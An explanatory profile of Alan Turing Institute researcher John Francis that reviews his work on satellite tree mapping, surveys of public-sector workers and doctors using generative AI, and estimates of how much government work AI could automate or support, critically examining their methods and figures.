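# John Francis, researcher on AI in public services at the Alan Turing Institute

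## Who is John Francis, and what is on record about the career?

John Francis is a data science researcher who has published at the Alan Turing Institute in London since 2022. Most of this work concerns artificial intelligence (AI) in public services. Francis co-wrote surveys of 938 public-sector workers and of doctors, and an estimate of how far AI could help with 143 million government transactions. Francis also helped develop text-analysis software, including the Consultation Analysis Tool, which sorts the public's replies to government proposals.

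Much of this research deals with generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images in response to a prompt. A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text and can then write, summarise and classify text.

### The Turing and its policy programme

The Alan Turing Institute, or the Turing, opened in 2015 as the UK's national centre for data science and added AI to its remit two years later, as Claridge reports in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (2025). It is an independent charity that receives public funding.

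The Alan Turing Institute's Public Policy Programme began in May 2018. Its aim was to develop research and tools that help governments use data and improve public services, according to the institute's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for public bodies that the programme funded. The Oxford Internet Institute announced in *OII's Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme* (2018) that Margetts, a political scientist, would lead it. Programme staff later worked with two government bodies to write the government's official guide to ethical and safe AI in the public sector. They also worked with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, to write guidance on explaining AI-assisted decisions.

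Francis publishes with AI for Public Services, a group inside the programme. An undated job notice from the Alan Turing Institute, *Research Associate, AI for Government*, describes the group as a new part of the programme that studies how AI is changing government and how those changes affect the quality of services. Jonathan Bright, previously at the Oxford Internet Institute, heads the group, according to a biography from AI Watch, a European Commission service.

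### From University College London to the Turing

The earliest dated record of Francis's career is a December 2022 paper with Stephen Law, *Estimating Chicago's tree cover and canopy height using multi-spectral satellite imagery*. Both listed the Turing and University College London (UCL) as affiliations. According to the acknowledgements, the work was part of the MSc in Social and Geographic Data Science at UCL's Department of Geography and was supported by the Turing and a public research grant.

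The paper doesn't include a joining date, so Francis may have been at the Turing while still a student, or may have moved there between finishing the project and publishing it. It also doesn't include a job title or earlier degree. In a sequel published with Law in April 2024, Francis listed only the Turing as an affiliation, with an institute email address.

### Measuring Chicago's trees

The tree research was already intended for public officials. City governments that plant trees need to know where the existing ones stand and how tall they are, and their data is often old. Airborne laser scanning (LiDAR) measures position and height very precisely, but it is expensive, so cities rarely repeat it. Francis and Law wanted to fill the gaps with aerial and satellite images. They trained a model to reproduce the laser results from images of Chicago, using data from 2017, when the city had both.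 They then ran the model on images from 2019, a year without a scan.

The first step was to turn the 2017 scan into a map of trees. To separate trees from buildings, Francis and Law compared near-infrared with red light in aerial photographs, because leaves reflect far more of the former. The usual measure is the normalised difference vegetation index:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

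They kept only the laser points over ground with an index above 0.05. They also discarded points below six feet, to exclude small shrubs, and above 80 feet, to exclude stray objects such as birds. From the remaining points they produced two layers, one marking whether each pixel belonged to a tree and the other giving its height. They used these layers as the "ground truth" for training and scoring the model.

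The model was a UNet, a type of neural network that compresses an image into coarse features and then builds a pixel-by-pixel map from them. It was trained simultaneously to find trees, estimate height, and pick out hard surfaces such as roads. Training on related tasks together can help a model because features useful for one task may be useful for the others. The data consisted of 9,535 image patches of 240 by 240 pixels, with a quarter held back for testing. Each patch had 14 bands of light, taken from aerial photographs at one-metre resolution and satellite images at 10 or 20 metres.

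Francis and Law scored tree location by intersection over union:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A is the set of pixels the model labels as tree, and B is the set labelled as tree in the laser data. A perfect match scores 1. The best of ten model versions scored 0.647, so about 65% of the pixels labelled as tree in either map were labelled as tree in both.

Combining the tasks made the model considerably better at finding trees. A model trained only for that task scored 0.476 on the same 14 bands. The extra bands mattered much less, since the combined model still scored 0.614 with only red, green and blue. But the best height estimates came from a model trained on height alone. Francis and Law suspected that their weighting of the tasks had favoured tree location.

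### Did tree cover grow, and was the census wrong?

Laser data from 2017 measured citywide tree cover at 4.8%, and the model estimated 5.9% for 2019. Francis and Law describe this as a slight increase, but it is weak evidence of growth because they had no 2019 scan to check the estimate against. They had also noticed that the model drew some trees slightly too large.

The overlap score is low enough to allow for such an error. If the model found every true tree pixel and then added false ones around them, an IoU of 0.647 would mean it overstated the tree area by a factor of 1/0.647, or about 1.55. The apparent growth from 4.8% to 5.9% is a factor of only 1.23. A fairer test would compare the model's own city-wide estimates for the two years, but the paper has no such estimate for 2017.

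Both figures are also far below those from a 2020 tree census by the Morton Arboretum, a tree research centre. Its staff counted trees in 268 plots, extrapolated to the whole city, and estimated about four million trees and a canopy cover of nearly 16%, including shrubs. Francis and Law argue that their lower figures may be more reliable because they are based on highly accurate laser data.

This is only partly convincing. The accuracy is positional, meaning that a laser point lies within a few centimetres of whatever the beam hit. The filters determine whether that point counts as tree, and the six-foot cut-off removes much of the low growth that the census included. Season could also matter, because surveyors often fly laser scans before the leaves are out, which would thin the apparent canopy. The paper does not give the time of year.

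Chance in the choice of plots is also unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Even if cover varied a great deal from plot to plot, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error for a simple random sample of 268 plots would be 20/√268, or about 1.2 points, against a gap of about 11. A difference in definition, or a bias in one of the methods, is more plausible. Recalculating the laser figure with low vegetation included would show how much of the gap comes from shrubs. Without that recalculation, the census and the scan measure different things, and the paper does not establish that the census was too high.

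The method's practical value depends more on the local detail than on the city-wide total. Francis and Law estimated cover for 46,149 census blocks and found the most in the north of the city and in the parks along its eastern edge. A planting programme could use such a map to rank neighbourhoods even if all the figures were somewhat too low, provided the error was similar everywhere.

### Moving the model to London

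A model that works in one city can fail in another with different houses, street layouts and cameras. Francis and Law (2024) tested this in *Exploring selective image matching methods for zero-shot and few-sample unsupervised domain adaptation* by applying a Chicago model to a London borough. They used 812 aerial images covering about 47 square kilometres and checked the results against local laser data.

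Francis and Law altered the London images so that their colours and contrasts resembled Chicago's. This took fewer resources than the obvious remedy, retraining the model, which needs labelled local data and computing power. For each London image, they drew Chicago images at random until they found one that could serve as a reference without too much loss of detail. They then compared four simple ways of matching the two images, and left the model unchanged.

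| Treatment of the London images | Tree-cover overlap (IoU), original model | Tree-cover overlap (IoU), after further training on London |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Pixel distribution adaptation, the best method for tree cover | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The model had scored 0.67 on Chicago's own images, so matching recovered about half of the loss when no further training was possible. Once the model had trained on about 650 London images, matching added almost nothing to the tree-cover score. Matching is mainly a fallback for places without ground truth or, as Francis and Law note, for secure computing environments where retraining would be very slow.

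Even as a fallback it is limited, because the method that was best for tree cover made the height estimates worse than no treatment at all, with an average error of 0.93 metres against 0.83. A different technique, Fourier domain adaptation, cut the height error to 0.59 metres but did not improve the tree cover estimates. Francis and Law could compare the methods because they had laser data for London. A city without such data would have to choose a method without testing it, and results from one pair of cities are weak evidence for that choice.

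The sequel also cites a 2023 journal article on tree planting by Francis, Law and Mathias Disney. The authors had thanked Disney in the first paper for advice on laser data.

### Collaborators, and other people called John Francis

From 2023, Francis's research shifts to government. The most regular co-authors on this work are Bright, Saba Esnaashari, Youmna Hashem, Deborah Morgan, Anton Poletaev and Vincent Straub. Esnaashari is a data scientist in the same team, with degrees in computer science and economics, according to Terrapinn's speaker biography, *Saba Esnaashari*. Bright, Esnaashari, Hashem and Morgan worked with Francis on the survey of public-sector workers. Straub was lead author on the study of government transactions, and Poletaev worked with Francis on extracting insights from large sets of documents.

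A computer science bibliography page, *John Francis*, lists nine titles from 2022 to 2025 that fit this career. They include the two tree papers, a review of how public bodies use algorithms to allocate resources, and a paper on getting good results from language models with very little data. The survey of public-sector workers appears twice, as a 2024 preprint and a March 2025 journal article. None of the nine has AI risk, safety or regulation as its stated subject. Any opinions in these papers are the joint opinions of their authors.

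The name is common, and automatic databases merge the records of people who share it. The same bibliography page has two further entries, for animations shown at the SIGGRAPH computer graphics conference in 1997 and 1998. They are almost certainly by somebody else, given the subject and the 24-year gap before the next item. A profile on a citation-counting site, Rankless' *John Francis*, is much less accurate. It lists 66 papers, many of them on marine animals or global trade, with about 1,600 citations and Bright among the co-authors, so its totals are useless as a measure of this Francis's work.

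An ORCID, a numerical identifier for a single researcher, is meant to prevent such mix-ups. The bibliography page gives 0000-0003-1405-4408. The number helps when it appears on a paper itself, but a database can attach it to someone else's paper, as the animation entries show, so the affiliation is a better check. A paper in data science or public policy with the Turing or UCL beside the name is very probably by this John Francis, and more so if it includes one of the regular co-authors.

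### The position in 2026

The Public Policy Programme, where Francis worked, no longer has a place at the Turing, although its formal status is unclear. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, pressed the institute to change its leadership and focus on defence. A whistleblowing complaint about the leadership followed in August, and the chief executive resigned. On 3 September, after both of the programme's co-directors had left, a parliamentarian asked the government about its "potential closure". The minister, Lord Vallance, neither confirmed nor denied the closure, replying that the institute was independent and was consulting internally on focusing on fewer projects (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

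Claridge reported that the Turing launched a new research programme in October 2025, centred on defence, national security, health and the environment, after cutting or completing 78 projects. The policy programme's web pages were still online in May 2026, but the newest item on its impact page dated from February 2025, and public policy was no longer among the main research areas in the site's menu. By June, the *Helen Margetts* page in the institute's research repository listed her public policy role under past affiliations. An October 2026 job advertisement in the Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* lists the institute's priorities as the environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research.

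The institute has since become more stable. A midterm review found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (30 November 2026).

It is unconfirmed whether Francis is still at the Alan Turing Institute. The April 2024 paper lists a Turing address and the bibliography runs to March 2025, but both predate the reorganisation.

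## What did the surveys Francis co-wrote find about public-sector workers and AI?

Francis and colleagues ran two surveys in the winter of 2023–24, about a year after ChatGPT came out. The first covered workers in five public services, and the second covered doctors. A minority in each already used generative AI. Most of these users thought it made them more productive, but few had clear guidance or enough training. Both surveys relied on people's own reports and did not test whether their work became faster or better.

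### The survey of 938 workers

*Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a November 2023 survey of 938 people who worked in the NHS, schools, universities, social care or the emergency services. Francis was the fourth of six authors. The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and paid them about £20 an hour.

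Respondents answered questions about three kinds of AI. Decision-support AI makes predictions, recommendations or rankings for a person who then decides. For example, it can help hospital staff prioritise emergency patients. Perceptive AI interprets images or sound, for example to check a passport photo. Generative AI was already the most common at work, where 22% of respondents used it, compared with 10% for decision-support AI and 9% for perceptive AI.

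Bright and colleagues linked this lead to how generative AI reaches workers. A hospital has to buy and install a triage system before its staff can use it, while anyone with an internet connection can open ChatGPT. They called this "bottom-up" adoption, in which individual workers take up a tool without waiting for their employer. Of the 209 users, 63% named ChatGPT as the system they used, and almost 60% used generative AI daily or weekly. They used it to draft emails, prepare lesson materials, write reports and get help with code.

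Generative AI use was 36% in universities and 31% in schools, but 17% in the NHS, 12% in the emergency services and 11% in social care. Education workers made up 43% of the sample and about 65% of the users, so the overall figure of 22% would probably be lower in a sample with the NHS and social care at their true size. Men were about 50% more likely than women to use it, and people under 30 were about three times as likely as people over 60.

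Many more respondents, 45%, were aware of generative AI use in their area of work. This figure can't be converted into a usage rate, because several respondents may have been thinking of the same colleague.

Two of the headline results from Bright and colleagues cover only the 209 people who used generative AI. Of these, 61% said they trusted its outputs and 32% said they had clear guidance at work. That 61% is about 127 people, or 14% of the whole sample. Non-users might well have been less trusting, since distrust is a good reason to avoid a tool. The guidance figure is arguably more worrying because it covers only people already using the technology, but it leaves out anyone who avoided it because their employer had clearly told them to.

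All respondents answered the questions about the future. Only 16% feared that AI would eventually replace their current job, though the figure was 25% in universities. More than three-quarters were optimistic that AI would improve public services, and 76% agreed that the UK was missing opportunities to use it for that purpose. This last statement is easy to agree with because it presupposes that the opportunities exist.

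### Could AI save NHS staff a day a week?

The largest potential benefit in the survey was less time spent on bureaucracy. NHS respondents estimated that it took up almost 50% of their working time and thought AI could reduce this to less than 30%, which would save about one day in a five-day week.

Workers estimated both the starting figure and the saving they expected, and nobody measured either. In the NHS sample, 83% of respondents did not use generative AI. The question was about AI in general, although the paper's summary attributes the saving to generative AI. Respondents were not asked to allow for the time they would spend checking the output.

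The order of the questions may have inflated the result too. Respondents first answered whether AI could reduce the time they spent on administration, and only those who said yes estimated by how much. Bright and colleagues don't explain how they counted everyone else in the average. A fall from 50% to 30% is a cut of 40%. If three-quarters of NHS workers expected a cut of that size and the rest expected none, the average cut would be 30%. Bureaucracy would then take up 35% of the week, and the saving would be three-quarters of a day.

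People who already used generative AI expected to save about two more hours a week than those who didn't. Bright and colleagues took this as a sign that users could see a real benefit. It could also be that optimists were more likely to try the tools.

### The survey of 929 doctors

For the second survey, Esnaashari, Hashem and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about 30,000 doctors from the UK medical register, and 929 completed the questionnaire between December 2023 and January 2024. Francis was third of the six authors on the resulting paper, *Exploring doctors’ perspectives on generative-AI and diagnostic-decision-support systems*. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors and keeps the register, says in *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* that it supported the study.

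In the previous 12 months, 29% of the doctors had used some form of AI in their practice. Sixteen percent had used generative AI, and the same share had used diagnostic decision support, which helps identify conditions or predict risk. Seven percent had used other systems, such as those that forecast staffing needs or missed appointments. Radiologists were the most likely to use AI (48%) and psychiatrists the least (11%).

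About half the doctors (52%) were optimistic about AI in healthcare, and 24% were pessimistic. Doctors who used AI were more likely to be optimistic (63%) than those who didn't (47%). Only 15% worried about their job security. But 12% agreed that they had enough training to understand their professional responsibilities when using AI, while 70% disagreed, and 30% understood who would be responsible if a decision involving AI was wrong.

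Esnaashari and colleagues also asked AI users about the system they used most often. For 113 doctors this was generative AI, and for 126 it was diagnostic decision support.

| Statement | Agreed, generative AI | Agreed, diagnostic decision support |
|---|---|---|
| It has increased my productivity | 62% | 45% |
| It improves my clinical decisions | 19% | 62% |
| I have had sufficient training on it | 15% | 56% |
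| I know how to raise concerns about it | 20% | 44% |
| I could explain its outputs to patients | 34% | 70% |

The two kinds of system are used for different tasks. A doctor who uses ChatGPT to reword a letter may save time but has little reason to expect it to improve diagnoses. So the 19% figure is not evidence that generative AI made decisions worse. Another 54% were neutral or said the question did not apply.

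The groups are also small. If they were simple random samples, the true gap on productivity could be between about 5 and 30 percentage points. The 43-point gap on clinical decisions is much too large to be due to chance.

The difference in training is consistent with doctors taking up generative AI on their own. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can train its staff to use it, but a doctor who opens a public chatbot may get no such training. Doctors with training were more likely to know how to raise concerns, although a single survey can't show that the training was the reason.

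Researchers later interviewed 17 of the survey's respondents between August and October 2024. The GMC's *Understanding doctors’ experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK* reports that these doctors considered themselves responsible for every decision that AI had informed. They wanted more training, and they wanted regulators to clarify responsibilities.

### How representative were the two samples?

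The doctors' survey invited 30,000 randomly selected doctors, which is a better way to get a representative sample than recruiting through Prolific, but only 929 (about 3%) replied.

Esnaashari and colleagues weighted the answers by age, gender, registration status and where each doctor had first qualified. If young doctors were less likely to respond, for example, weighting gives more influence to those who did, so that young doctors count in proportion to their share of the register. But if the young doctors who replied were unusually interested in AI, weighting still gives them more influence, because it cannot correct for differences within a group.

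At this response rate, a small difference in willingness to reply could greatly distort the result. If 5.3% of AI users replied but only 2.65% of other doctors did, the survey would find that 29% used AI when the true share was 17%. There is no evidence that the imbalance was this large, but Esnaashari and colleagues acknowledged that doctors interested in AI may have been more willing to take part.

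The Prolific sample has no comparable response rate because respondents had already chosen to join a paid online panel. People who do paid tasks online are probably more comfortable with new software than the average care worker or paramedic. Bright and colleagues warned of this bias. They also didn't know what jobs their respondents did, so a "school" worker might be a teacher or an IT technician.

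The results for generative AI were nonetheless close, with 17% of NHS workers and 16% of doctors using it. *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* (Kharko, Locher and colleagues, 2025) reports a third survey, conducted in February 2024 through a website for doctors. Of the 1,006 general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) who took part, 20% had used generative AI in clinical practice. The similarity of the three figures is mildly reassuring, but all three samples may lean towards people who like technology, and the questions covered different periods and kinds of work.

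### Did use keep growing?

Both surveys cover 2023–24, and later ones found much higher use. In March 2025 several of Francis's co-authors ran another survey on Prolific, covering four regions. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, which Francis did not co-write. The GP survey is now annual. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025) report the second round in *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, and Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026) report the third in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*.

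| Fieldwork | UK respondents | Use of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 938 workers in five services | 22%, current users |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 929 doctors | 16%, in the past 12 months |
| February 2024 | 1,006 GPs | 20%, in clinical practice |
| January 2025 | 1,005 GPs | 25%, in clinical practice |
| March 2025 | 999 public-sector workers | 55%, current and former users |
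| January 2026 | 1,004 GPs | 52%, in clinical practice |

The rise from 22% to 55% between the two Prolific surveys is partly due to a change of definition, because the later figure includes people who had stopped using generative AI. The later sample also covers a wider range of jobs, including central and local government. Across all four regions, 63% of respondents currently used some kind of AI and 11% had stopped using it. If UK users of generative AI had stopped at the same rate, current use would be about 47%, still more than double the 2023 figure.

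The GP series is a better guide to the trend because the researchers kept the same core questions and recruited through the same website. But different volunteers answered each year, and they may be keener on digital tools than other GPs.

### Was adoption ahead of guidance and training?

Bright and colleagues concluded that the public sector was taking up generative AI "in a disorganised fashion without clear guidelines". The government had published advice for civil servants in 2023, but Bright and colleagues questioned whether workers knew about it or found it useful. Esnaashari and colleagues called for guidelines and training programmes for doctors.

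Later evidence mostly supports them. Blease and colleagues found that in January 2025, 95% of GPs had received no training in generative AI from their employer. Only 3% reported that their employer had prohibited it, but 85% had received no encouragement to use it.

The government published a fuller AI Playbook in February 2025. It drew on research in 2023 and 2024 with more than 150 participants from over 20 departments, in which the Government Digital Service (GDS, 2025) found that staff outside digital roles needed clear and consistent guidance. That summer, only 32% of 287 public servants thought their organisation provided enough guidance, according to Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* (2025). The 2023 figure was also 32%, but the two are hard to compare because the 2025 respondents worked in finance, transformation and digital roles and answered a different question. About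 42% had come across errors caused by generative AI in their work, which neither of Francis's surveys measured.

Public First's undated factsheet *Public Sector AI Adoption* gives similar results for 345 UK public-sector workers. Of these, 54% had received no AI training, and about two in five were unsure what they were allowed to use AI for. Google, which sells AI tools, sponsored the research.

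It is less clear whether workers still mostly find AI tools themselves rather than get them from their employers. In the March 2025 survey, 61% of UK respondents had used some kind of AI, while only 36% reported that their organisation had adopted it. But in a 2025 poll of 2,108 GPs, 13% used tools from their practice, 11% used tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025).

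The 2026 GP survey also suggests that employers are playing a growing role. Nearly half of the users had tried Heidi Health, a specialised medical tool, and use rose from 32% in the smallest practices to 58% in the largest. Blease and colleagues linked this pattern to large practices' better infrastructure.

Workers outside the public sector also seem to be adopting AI largely by choice. YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* found that only 25% of British workers who use AI do so because their employer makes them. Some of the other 75% may still be using tools their employer provided.

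### Workers' views and the public's views

Public-sector workers' views are a poor guide to public opinion. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) covers 2,027 NHS staff and about 8,000 members of the public, surveyed in 2025. Using AI in patient care was supported by 80% of staff and 54% of the public. Half of the staff thought AI was more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness, compared with 24% of the public. The optimism in Francis's surveys comes from people who provide services, and patients or benefit claimants may not share it.

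The Turing also worked on two national surveys of public attitudes with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. Neither *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 2023) nor its successor of the same title (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) lists Francis as an author or contributor. Margetts and Enock worked on the first and Margetts contributed to the second, which may be why readers associate the surveys with Francis's group.

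## Where in government could AI help, and what should be checked first?

Francis co-wrote two estimates of AI's potential to help with government work. A 2024 study rated 84% of 143 million yearly transactions as highly automatable, and a 2025 report estimated that generative AI could support about 41% of public-sector working time. But staff in government trials of an AI assistant reported much smaller time savings, and one department found no evidence of higher productivity.

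Before making these estimates, Francis and five of the regular co-authors wrote three papers, all from 2023, about how institutions should judge AI.

### Performance, knowledge and values

People who assess AI come from several fields and often use the same word differently. To a computer scientist, "fairness" may mean a statistical comparison between groups, while a lawyer may think of a right not to face discrimination. Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption*, sorted such terms into three domains:

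- **Operational** terms describe how well a system works. Accuracy, for example, can be the percentage of correct predictions.
- **Epistemic** terms describe what people can know about a system, such as whether they can interpret its results.
- **Normative** terms describe values and rights, such as fairness and privacy.

One of their examples is the government website GOV.UK, which uses machine learning to guide people through its services. An operational check would test whether the suggested links are relevant. An epistemic check would test whether staff can explain why a link appeared. Normative checks would cover bias, the use of personal data and access for people with old devices.

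Straub and colleagues want institutions to consider all three domains before adopting a system, and to match the checks to the stakes. Written records of the data and model may be enough for a local council's link recommender, but a health service that uses similar software to recommend medication may also need a procedure for human review.

The framework helps institutions spot omissions, but it can't resolve conflicts between desirable qualities. If the more accurate of two systems is harder to explain, an institution still has to decide which quality matters more. Straub and colleagues left open how far it is acceptable to focus on one domain at the expense of the others.

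### Who would oversee the system?

A common safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who can step in before an AI system causes harm. In *'Team-in-the-loop'*, Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) argued that this overlooks how professionals often supervise decisions in teams. They used a method from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people organise shared activities. Her "rules in use" are the dos and don'ts, written or unwritten, that people learn on the job.

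Ostrom divided these rules into seven types. Morgan and colleagues applied them to the supervision of treatment decisions in the NHS.

| Rule | Existing practice | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Position: which roles exist | Junior doctors work under consultants, and liability depends on the role | Teams may need data specialists, but few hold senior posts |
| Boundary: who can enter or leave a role | Doctors need training and a licence | Automation may remove tasks that teach juniors how to supervise |
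| Aggregation: how a group reaches a decision | Specialists and the patient contribute, and a named consultant is responsible | Staff may defer to the system and rule out options too early |
| Information: what participants know | Consultants question juniors about their reasoning | Staff may receive more information than they can use |
| Payoff: rewards and sanctions | Supervising juniors can help a career, and failures can bring sanctions | Staff may have less incentive to supervise software |
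| Scope: which outcomes are possible | National guidance shapes the treatment options | A recommendation may conflict with the doctor's decision |
| Choice: what each person may do | Juniors' freedom to act depends partly on how far seniors trust them | The system may suggest more options, so its role needs clear limits |

Suppose a junior doctor brings a consultant a treatment plan based on an AI recommendation. The consultant would normally ask why the junior chose it and what else they had considered. If the junior can only repeat the recommendation, a consultant who approves the plan does so without the usual check. A hospital should find out in advance who will question the system's output, and whether they will have the time, information and authority to reject it.

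Morgan and colleagues drew mainly on existing literature and did not observe a team using AI. They presented the example as a direction for research, so the effects in the table are possibilities that a hospital would need to test.

### What should an allocation algorithm aim for?

Public bodies also use algorithms to decide who receives scarce resources first. Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues (2023) screened 1,070 search results from 2020 to 2023 and analysed 75 papers for *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources*. Most of the papers (71%) were about healthcare, so the review is a weaker guide to welfare and homelessness services.

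Esnaashari and colleagues distinguished human-oriented from resource-oriented goals. For example, a hospital might try to minimise patients' waiting time with a fixed number of beds, which is human-oriented, or minimise the number of beds while keeping to a maximum waiting time, which is resource-oriented. About 76% of the papers had human-oriented goals.

They also separated aggregate from individual approaches. An aggregate approach looks for the best result across everyone, such as the highest average survival rate, usually with mathematical optimisation. An individual approach ranks people, often with machine learning. At least 60% of the papers used an aggregate approach.

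The choice of goal can completely change who gets help. Imagine three patients and one treatment:

| Patient | Chance of survival without treatment | Chance of survival with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% |
| B | 30% | 70% |
| C | 5% | 10% |

A rule that favours the best outcome picks A, one that favours the greatest benefit picks B, and one that favours the most vulnerable picks C. Greater accuracy will not settle which rule is right. In the review, healthcare and disaster papers most often prioritised vulnerability, while transplant papers most often prioritised outcomes.

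Among papers that reported figures for both the old and new systems, algorithms on average improved waiting times by 49%, use of resources by 46% and survival by 20%. These averages probably overstate the benefits, because researchers with good results have more reason to report them.

Only 32% of the 75 papers in the review gave an ethical basis for their goal, around 20% showed concern for interpretability, and three checked for bias. These findings suggest that a public body should ask who chose the goal and why, whether staff can explain a decision and change the goal later, and whether anyone has tested for bias.

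A bias test may also need repeating when resources run short. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) examines two common designs, one that ranks people by category and one that adds up weighted factors. It shows that, under some conditions, the relative gap between groups can grow without limit as resources become scarcer.

For example, suppose two groups' priority scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. If the cut-off is the higher group's average, 50% of that group and 31% of the other receive help, a ratio of 1.6. If a shortage raises the cut-off by two standard deviations, the shares fall to 2.3% and 0.6%, and the ratio rises to 3.7.

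### Counting 143 million transactions

In *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of central government's work with the public could be automated by AI. They started with 377 online services from 57 organisations, drawn from a list maintained by civil servants who work on digital services. The list excluded local government and the NHS.

They then needed the number of transactions for each service. Past records and web searches provided figures for 118. For the rest, Bright and Francis built a statistical model that estimated transactions from the type of service and the number of visits to its web page. The model accounted for about 81% of the variation in the data used to fit it (R² = 0.81).

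The total was about 965 million transactions a year, of which 866 million came from recorded figures and 99 million from the model. Errors in the model would not affect the total much, as Straub and colleagues concluded, but they could matter more for the services that AI might help with. More than 600 million of the recorded transactions came from one service, which lets people check whether a vehicle is taxed. Without that service, the model's estimates make up at least 27% of the rest.

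The researchers next reviewed all 377 services by hand and identified 201 that required an official decision, such as whether to issue a passport. These handled the 143 million transactions. Most of the others either only provided information, which computers already did, or had too little data for the researchers to classify.

To score the 201 services, the researchers read each one's web page and guidance and worked out what officials would have to do. They chose matching tasks from an international list of 193, with an average of 7.1 tasks per service. Common ones included checking information and filing documents. They classed each task as routine or non-routine, and calculated:

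Automatability score = routine tasks / all tasks

A service with six routine tasks out of eight would score 0.75. Following earlier work in labour economics, Straub and colleagues treated this score as the threshold for "highly automatable". The 149 services that met it handled 84% of the 143 million transactions. Driving services scored highly, while appeals against visa and immigration decisions scored among the lowest.

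The score was designed for routine work, so the team separately examined 20 low-scoring services for their potential to use generative AI. They rated 14 as having medium potential and one as having high potential.

The largest weakness is that every task counts equally, because the researchers had no data on how long each one took. For example, a service with seven one-minute routine tasks and one 30-minute judgement would score 0.88, although the routine tasks take up only 19% of the time.

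Straub and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They also had no measure of how much work was already automated, so a service could score highly even if there was little work left to automate. They inferred the tasks from public web pages without working with the officials who ran the services.

Other omissions make the count too low. It included about 444,000 new claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but not the work of maintaining almost 1.4 million existing ones.

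### What is one minute per transaction worth?

Saving one minute on each of the 143 million transactions would save about 2.4 million hours a year:

143,000,000 / 60 ≈ 2,400,000 hours

Straub and colleagues themselves estimate about 2 million hours, because they counted only the 84% rated highly automatable. They assumed a working year of about 1,700 hours, so this is roughly 1,200 years of work. The UK had about 500,000 civil servants, so the saving would equal around 0.24% of the workforce.

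The one-minute saving is an illustration that nobody has measured, and the true saving could be much larger or smaller. Mistakes would also reduce it. If automation saved one minute per case but 2% of cases went wrong and took 30 minutes each to fix, corrections would take an average of 0.6 minutes per case. That is 60% of the saving, before counting software, training or harm to the people affected.

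Automating a service also costs more when the service changes. Straub and colleagues found that many services had appeared or changed within a few years, partly because of Covid-19 and Brexit. They recommended automating general procedures, such as checking documents, that could outlast any single service.

The researchers hoped AI would free the staff for work that needs judgement, and did not expect it to replace them directly. Bright said in *Turing Institute*, a Computer Weekly article about the study, that accurate and responsible automation would take "a lot of work" but that the benefits justified the investment. Jon Richards of Unison, a public service union, warned employers against using AI simply to cut jobs.

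### How 41% of working time became "supportable"

The 2025 estimate covers a much wider range of work, including schools and hospitals. *Mapping the Potential* (Hashem, Bright and colleagues, 2025) used a pilot survey by the Office for National Statistics in which public-sector workers kept diaries of how they spent their time. According to *Working time in the public sector* (Nguyen, 2025), 1,915 participants each recorded two 24-hour periods. They only completed diaries for days they worked.

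Francis was the sixth of seven authors on the Turing report. The team scored 91 work activities from 0 to 1 for how well they suited generative AI, as Werner (2025) explains in *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*. They considered how complex each activity was, how much it depended on personal contact and how serious errors would be. They then combined the scores to estimate generative AI's potential in different jobs and sectors.

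An example with invented scores shows how this kind of calculation can work. If someone spends an hour on emails, scored 0.7, and an hour meeting the public, scored 0.1, AI could support 42 minutes of the first hour and six minutes of the second. That is 48 of the 120 minutes, or 40%.

Emails, document preparation and data analysis were among the tasks with the most potential for AI support. AI could support 49% of working time in education and 33% in healthcare, where more of the work depends on personal contact. The share was 38% for frontline workers and 46% for others. Hashem and colleagues advised particular care with sensitive information, high-stakes communication and decisions that could affect someone's liberty or wellbeing.

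"Support" does not mean that AI would do the work or that the time would be saved. The UK government's June 2025 press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, blurred the difference between supporting work and reducing it. It reported that AI could support up to 75% of the nearly 100 minutes a day that teachers spend on lesson planning. But for the 30 minutes a day that civil servants spend on emails, it claimed that AI "could cut this effort by over 70%".

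A 70% cut would save 21 minutes. If a civil servant then spent 12 minutes writing instructions and correcting drafts, the net saving would be nine minutes. A full assessment would also include the software's cost, and Werner notes that the Turing report did not assess financial costs.

### What did government trials find?

In the largest trial, 20,000 government employees had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, from September to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day. That is 6% of a standard working day of about 7.3 hours, compared with the 41% of time that AI could theoretically support. It is also far less than the day a week that NHS staff in the 2023 survey had hoped to save.

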